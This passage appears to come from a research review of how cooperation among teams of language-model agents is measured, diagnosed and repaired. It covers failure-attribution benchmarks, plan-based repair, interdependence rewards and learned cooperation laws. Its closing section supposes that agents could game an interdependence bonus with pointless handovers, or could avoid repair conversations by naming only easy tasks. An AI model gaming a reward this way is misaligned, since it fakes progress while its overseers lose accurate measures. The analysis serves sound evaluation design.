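The clearest support for the measures comes from letting the guide in the Map Task see the follower's drawing. A guide who can see a mistake can correct it, so both the follower's revisions and the route's accuracy should increase. Each increased in six of the eight cases. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with the ordinary prompt and 0.97 with the theory prompt. Chen and colleagues write that revisions increased for all agents, but Llama-4's followers made none in either condition.

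Their main text says the guide could see the drawing in the baseline condition, but their appendix says it could not. The results and discussion make sense only if the appendix is right.

### Confidence and similarity as measures

The questions after each action produced two more measures, the agents' confidence in their shared understanding and the similarity of their answers. In DayTrader with the theory prompt, every model cooperated less in a group of nine than in a group of three, and Qwen3.6's cooperation rate fell from 56.8% to zero. Yet confidence rose or stayed the same for all four models. An experimenter who relied on the agents' reported confidence would have concluded that the larger groups were doing at least as well as the smaller ones.

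The similarity of the agents' answers also rose with group size in DayTrader. Chen and colleagues read the logs and found that agents were converging on private investment to avoid losing out if others did the same. The agents understood one another and agreed not to cooperate. As with plan coherence, the value of agreement depends on what the agents agree on.

Asking an agent about its partners' intentions after every action might change the agent's behaviour by prompting it to think about those intentions. Running some sessions without the questions would show whether it does.

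The results also seem to rest on very few sessions. Every accuracy score in Hidden Profile is 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, as a single vote among three agents would give. Chen and colleagues report that the theory prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% for two models under the word limit, but this change could be one group of three choosing differently. In Shape Factory, Llama-4 and Qwen3.6 with the ordinary prompt have the same average wealth and the same rate of accepted trades in all five conditions. Two different models would hardly ever match like this, so one set of results may have been entered twice.

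*CollabSim*'s method is therefore more convincing than its conclusions about any model. The paper's main idea carries over easily to embodied teams, and copying it takes little effort in a simulated world.

### Different partners and smooth progress

Experimenters can also change the partner. *CollabBench* (2026) has an agent work with simulated people in household and cooking games. These people have different personalities, and one might be anxious, indecisive and quick to send messages. As expected, these partners made the work harder. The household tasks took 9.3% more steps than with standard partners, and the cooking score fell by 23.1%.

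*CollabBench* scores the task and the relationship separately. The task measures include the game score, how much it varies and the number of tokens used. The relationship measures are helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. A single combined score would hide the difference between an agent that finishes quickly but bosses its partner around and a kind one that spends its time on reassurance.

After training that rewarded task performance and good treatment of partners, the agents' scores rose by 19.5% on the first and 24.4% on the second. These gains show that the training worked, but they are weaker evidence that people would prefer these agents, because the training rewarded the same qualities and the partners were simulated. It is also unclear what empathy would add to teams made up only of language-model agents unless it changed what the agents did.

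Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, object to another shortcut, treating smooth collaboration as good collaboration. They picture a task as a disk with the problem at the centre and possible solutions around the edge. Distance from the centre represents progress, and direction represents the kind of solution. A team whose members agree on everything can go straight to the edge and end up with a mediocre solution, while a team that argues, backs up and tries another direction takes longer but may find a better one. A measure that counts every step back as failure would favour the first team.

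This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it applies more strongly to choosing what to do next than to carrying out a choice already made. Once three agents have chosen an iron deposit, there is little left to explore, and arguing at the deposit mostly wastes time. But a team in MA-Crafter that keeps gathering nearby wood can have few interruptions, no missed meetings and nearly perfect constraint scores, while a team that stops to discuss whether it should be making pickaxes looks worse on every measure of overhead until the pickaxes improve its results. Interruptions and replanning should therefore be treated as overhead and weighed against results, and a low count should not be treated as an achievement in itself.

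### Tests for the iron measures

The constraint scores from earlier sections are easy to test, because an experimenter can replace one language-model agent with a simple program that makes a known mistake. Each change should move some measures and leave others alone:

| Change | What should get worse | What should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| One agent always strikes the iron three steps late | Timing deficit | Tool deficit |
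| One agent has a wooden pickaxe and can't replace it | Tool deficit | Timing deficit |
| Agents in CUBE can no longer see one another's positions | Position and timing deficits, especially in silent teams | Success with blocks that one agent can push |
| The agents have different names | Nothing | Everything |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because if a late agent made every deficit rise by the same amount, a reader could tell from the scores that something was wrong, but not what.

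Renaming the agents should not affect cooperation, but the scores will still shift a little because language-model agents behave differently each time. The size of that shift is a practical estimate of the noise. If renaming the agents moves a team's score by 60 points, noise is enough to explain a 55-point advantage for teams with a leader.

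## Finding where cooperation breaks down and repairing it

A timing deficit that passes these tests can show that a team keeps missing its meetings. To help the team, a researcher also needs to trace each failure back through the log to find out which agents were late and why.

### Working backwards from a failure

Suppose the team that missed its meeting at step 74 never tries for iron again. The agents gather wood until the run ends at step 200, without a diamond. Starting from the end, a researcher can find the following:

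| Question | Answer from the log |
|---|---|
| Which task blocked the goal? | Collecting iron, because nobody could make an iron pickaxe without it |
| Which constraint failed? | Timing, in the attempt at step 74 |
| Which agent missed it? | Agent 2, which stood at the deposit and did nothing |
| Which plan led to that? | Walk to the iron, wait one step, collect |
| Which message came before the plan? | Agent 0's proposal to collect at step 74 |
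| What went wrong after that? | A cow delayed Agent 2's walk by one step |

In the next log entry, at step 75, Agent 2 struck the iron as the other two walked away. If Agents 0 and 1 had stayed and tried once more, all three would have got the iron. Agent 2 could also have avoided the failure by not waiting after it arrived late, so blaming it alone would overlook one of the two remedies. A researcher can test each remedy by replaying the run with that decision changed.

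### The failure time in EmCoop

Yang and colleagues propose a statistical version of this search in EmCoop. Their model is the probability

*P*(*C*⁻ at τ | stages and messages shortly before τ),

where τ is the time of the failure and *C*⁻ is the set of constraints that the team is violating at that time. The stages are reasoning, waiting, executing and interrupted. With enough failed runs, a researcher could use the model to learn, for example, whether timing failures tend to follow a burst of interruptions.

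The weakness is the choice of τ, the step at which an unsuccessful episode ends. In the example, τ is step 200, which is 126 steps after the missed meeting. By then nobody is near the iron, so the position, timing and participation constraints are all unmet, and any recent messages are about wood. Every other unfinished task in the run has the same failure time. Yang and colleagues report traces and averages on where cooperation breaks down, but no estimates from this model, so nobody knows how well it works.

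*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures, locates a failure at the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. This definition doesn't depend on when the episode ends, but it can still miss the mistake when there is a time limit. After step 74 the team could have tried again, so failure was not yet inevitable. If getting iron and then a diamond takes at least 60 steps, failure became inevitable soon after step 140, when the agents were only picking up wood.

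A more useful method for embodied teams is to continue the run many times from several saved points and compare how often the team succeeds. If the team gets the diamond in 70% of continuations from step 70 but only 35% from step 76, the meeting it missed between those steps halved its chances.

### Programs that look for the mistake

Reading logs takes time, so since 2025 researchers have been building programs that read the log of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the decisive mistake. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the program names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times in a run.

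*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first large test of how well methods identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. It uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results have improved since then. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have a language model turn the log into a graph, with links showing where later work reused something from earlier work. A second model starts from a suspicious point and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier point only if the original log confirms that the error came from there. These are their results with Claude Opus 5 on the two parts of Who&When:

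| Source of the logs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that an algorithm generated | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Systems that people designed | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The previous best step accuracy on the first part was 51.6%, so the program found the exact step in about four more of that part's 125 logs. It came within three steps of the labelled mistake in 84% of the 125, which is often close enough for a person to know where to start reading.

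When Bakish and colleagues grouped each agent's consecutive steps in the log, step accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, but only from 46.4% to 48.8% with Opus 5. An embodied log has far more steps than a conversation, so grouping primitive actions under the plan they belong to is probably worthwhile for both people and programs.

High accuracy can be misleading, however. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always picks the last step, whatever the log contains, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. The rule did little better than chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule, and some published methods still have a clear advantage by that standard.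 Always picking the last step would score 100% on EmCoop's failure time.

Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that handle airline and retail customers' requests, and found that an action made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. A team that gathers wood until time runs out fails in a similar way, and a researcher would do better to ask why it never tried for iron than to search for a decisive step.

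One way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting a single error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed. The same could be done in MA-Crafter by making one agent strike late. Mistakes that agents make on their own may be harder to find, since several small ones can add up to a failure.

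These benchmarks also fit embodied teams imperfectly because they typically treat a log as a sequence in which one agent acts at each step. In MA-Crafter, every agent acts at every step, and a timing failure results from the combination of their actions. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents to be at fault, each with its own steps and types of error. This would suit the missed meeting, where Agent 2 waited at step 74 and the other two left at step 75.

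### Telling agents what a task still needs

The simplest repair is to tell agents which requirements they haven't met. Yang and colleagues tried this in EmCoop with three DeepSeek-V3.2 agents, one of them a leader, in the hard setting of MA-Crafter. Whenever the leader sent a message, the software attached four facts about the task:

- how many agents it needed,
- what share of them were taking part,
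- which agents those were, and
- which other tasks or tools it depended on.

For a stone deposit that needs three agents, the followers might learn that only Agents 0 and 1 were taking part. Agent 2 could then infer that it was needed at the deposit, even if the leader had mistakenly sent it elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues report that agents with this feedback could collect multiple resources within 20 steps. They define the effect of feedback as the difference in success with and without it, but they give no success rates for either condition in the case study, so we can't tell from it how much the feedback helped.

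The feedback may also have worked by giving agents facts they could not see. A program with access to the whole simulated world can detect exactly who is taking part, whereas robots would need sensors or messages to find out. A fair test would compare the full feedback with a version that lists only the task's fixed requirements. If the shorter version worked as well, the agents would not need constant updates on their teammates.

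### Predicting a failure before it happens

Feedback of this kind describes the present. COOP²-Repair, a method that Yang and colleagues added in the second version of their paper, uses the agents' plans to predict which constraints they will fail to meet. It runs before each environment step, once every agent has a plan:

1. It groups the agents by the task named in their plans.
2. For each group, it estimates the probability that the agents' remaining actions will satisfy each constraint.
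3. It compares each estimate with a threshold. If any falls below, it predicts that the group will fail.
4. It opens a conversation among the agents in that group and tells them the task, who is in the group and which constraints they are likely to miss.
5. The agents talk and revise their plans. They may contact others, whose work the method interrupts so that they can join.
6. It then puts the task on a cooldown, a period in which it will not open another conversation about the same task.

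In the iron example, Repair would have no reason to step in at step 71, because all three plans lead to a strike at step 74. By step 73 the cow has caused a mismatch:

| Agent | Remaining plan at step 73 | Step at which it would collect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait one step, collect | 74 |
| 1 | Move one cell, collect | 74 |
| 2 | Move one cell, wait one step, collect | 75 |

An estimator that counted the remaining actions would give a low probability that the timing constraint would be met. In the conversation that followed, Agent 2 could drop its wait, and the team would get the iron at step 74. Repair is useful here because Agent 2 could not send a message while carrying out its plan. The method gives agents a chance to talk when a plan has gone wrong, even if none of them has noticed.

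The prediction's accuracy depends on estimates that come from simple rules. Yang and colleagues leave training a model to make these estimates for future work. The rules must estimate how long each walk will take, which is uncertain because of the cows. The cooldown keeps agents from discussing the same task at every step, but it would also prevent a second conversation if another cow appeared during that time.

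Using stated plans to form the groups can also cause mistakes. If Agent 2's plan names the iron but its actions lead to the coal, Repair will include Agent 2 in the conversation, which may be useful. If Agent 2's plan names the coal, Repair will count only two agents going to the iron and predict a shortage. Those two can then ask Agent 2 to join them, if they think of it.

### What the evidence for Repair shows

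The abstract of COOP² reports that Repair improved task success and constraint satisfaction across two environments and three communication structures, but required more communication and decision-making. Neither the abstract nor the appendix of additional results gives numbers for these effects. The appendix contains traces, a table of CUBE scores and sample messages, but does not compare teams with and without Repair.

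The extra cost could be large. Suppose Repair opens 40 conversations in a run and each delays the team by 15 seconds. That takes ten minutes, or half of a 20-minute budget. Whether it is worth it depends on how many of the predicted failures would really have happened. An experimenter can find out by running the predictor silently, without opening any conversations. Here are invented results for 100 group plans:

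| | The plan fails | The plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Repair predicts failure | 24 | 16 |
| Repair predicts success | 6 | 54 |

The predictor catches 24 of the 30 failures, but 16 of the 40 conversations it triggers would be about plans that were going to work. Raising the thresholds would catch more failures and cause more needless conversations.

The next step would be to run teams on the same maps without Repair, with Repair, and with the same number of conversations opened at random moments instead. If the random conversations helped as much as Repair, the benefit would come from the extra opportunities to talk and not from predicting which constraint would fail.

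### Rewarding interdependence

Feedback and Repair help agents during a run. Training can change how they behave in later runs. Biswas and colleagues added constructive interdependence, their count of useful handovers, to the reward for three of the cooking agents they had tested, FCP, MEP and HSP:

training reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence.

They trained each agent for 5 million steps with this reward and again with the task reward alone. Constructive interdependence rose throughout training with the new reward and hardly changed with the task reward alone, while agents earned about the same task reward in both cases.

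Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The retrained agents made more handovers but no more soup. Retraining might still help when they work with a new partner, since before it the agents had ignored most of people's attempts to start a handover. Testing the retrained agents with people would show whether they now accept more of these attempts.

### Learning rules from failed runs

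*LLawCo* trains language-model agents on rules of cooperation, which it calls laws. The training has five stages:

1. Pairs of agents attempt household tasks, and a language model reads the reasoning from each failed run and writes down why it failed.
2. The model condenses these reasons into at most five laws, such as "Wait for partner" or "Talk when necessary".
3. It picks out the successful runs in which the agents' actions agreed with the laws.
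4. For each action in those runs, it writes a justification based on the most relevant law.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the justifications and actions, so that it learns to cite a law and then act on it.

The same model does all of this, with no help from a stronger one. The researchers tested the method with four older models on PARTNR-Dialog, a set of household tasks, and on the transport tasks of TDW-MAT. These are the success rates on PARTNR-Dialog:

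| Model | Silent agents | Best other method with talking | *LLawCo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62% | 52% | 57% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 64% | 70% | 74% |

The paper reports average gains of 4.5 points on PARTNR-Dialog and 6.8 on TDW-MAT over the strongest method in which agents talk. Those figures match a comparison with one fixed method on each benchmark, but against the best rival for each model, the gains average about 3.8 and 5.8 points. With the smallest model, silent agents did better than any that talked, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited ability to use messages.

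The laws affect what agents choose. In 100 test queries on TDW-MAT, agents sent a message 55% of the time with no laws and 92% with the learned ones. Replacing "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action" lowered the rate to 19%. An operator could therefore adjust an agent's behaviour by editing a sentence. The test measured only which actions agents chose, not whether the extra messages helped.

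It is less clear that agents need to learn the laws from their own failures. With Qwen-3-14B, success was 74% with learned laws, 73% with human-written laws and 67% with none. Three complete runs of the method gave between 72% and 74%, so the one-point advantage over human-written laws could be chance. Success also depended on the number of laws, falling to 68% with three and 67% with ten.

The first stage of training depends on the model's diagnosis of each failure, and the results on Who&When suggest that such diagnoses are often wrong. Condensing many diagnoses into a few general laws probably cancels out some of the errors. But if the model regularly blamed poor communication for failures caused by bad navigation, its laws would lead agents to talk more. Checking a sample of its diagnoses against the constraint record would reveal this. All the tests used two agents, and the researchers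 warn that longer conversations and harder credit assignment could cause problems in larger teams.

### When a measure becomes the target

A measure that works well for observing agents may stop working once agents have a reason to raise it. Suppose two cooks in an open kitchen earn a bonus for constructive interdependence. Cook B is standing next to the onions and could take one, but Cook A takes one and puts it on the counter for Cook B to pick up. The onion never goes back to Cook A and ends up in a soup that the team serves, so the handover counts as constructive even though it wasted time.

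The non-looping condition stops the cooks from earning a bonus by passing the same onion back and forth, and the requirement that the onion reach the goal stops them from filling the counter with onions nobody cooks. But neither condition requires the handover to help. In a larger team, five agents could pass an onion down a line and be credited with four interdependencies when one agent could have carried it. The "passed temporarily" label that Biswas and colleagues suggest for useful round trips could also let agents earn a bonus for pointless ones, because an object that comes back with a new label is no longer in the same state.

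How tempting this is depends on the weight of the bonus. Suppose a soup is worth 20 points and the cooks can make four needless handovers for each one, three onions and a dish:

| Weight on interdependence | Bonus per soup | Share of soups worth giving up for the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | Up to 6% |
| 1 | 4 | Up to 17% |
| 5 | 20 | Up to 50% |

With the weight that Biswas and colleagues used, the cooks would gain only from handovers that reduced their soup output very little. Their finding that task reward stayed about the same is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't rule out needless handovers, whereas counting how many saved time would.

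To test whether a handover helped, an experimenter could replay the run from just before it, with the receiver fetching the item itself, and reward the handover only if the team finishes later in the replay. Replaying every handover during training would take a lot of compute, but a random sample would be enough to check whether the agents had learned to help or just to pass items around.

Repair could create a similar problem if training penalised agents for the conversations it opened. The agents could avoid these conversations by planning better, or by naming only tasks that one agent can do alone, such as collecting wood. Both would reduce the number of predicted failures, so an experimenter would also need to check how much iron the team collected.

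It also helps to reserve some measures for testing and not train on them. *Beyond Task Success* checks whether the team completed the order, but also looks for repeated work, late responses, unhelpful messages and trouble when a partner changes. Agents that had learned to make needless handovers would probably do badly on the check for repeated work, since each handover adds actions that weren't needed to make the soup.
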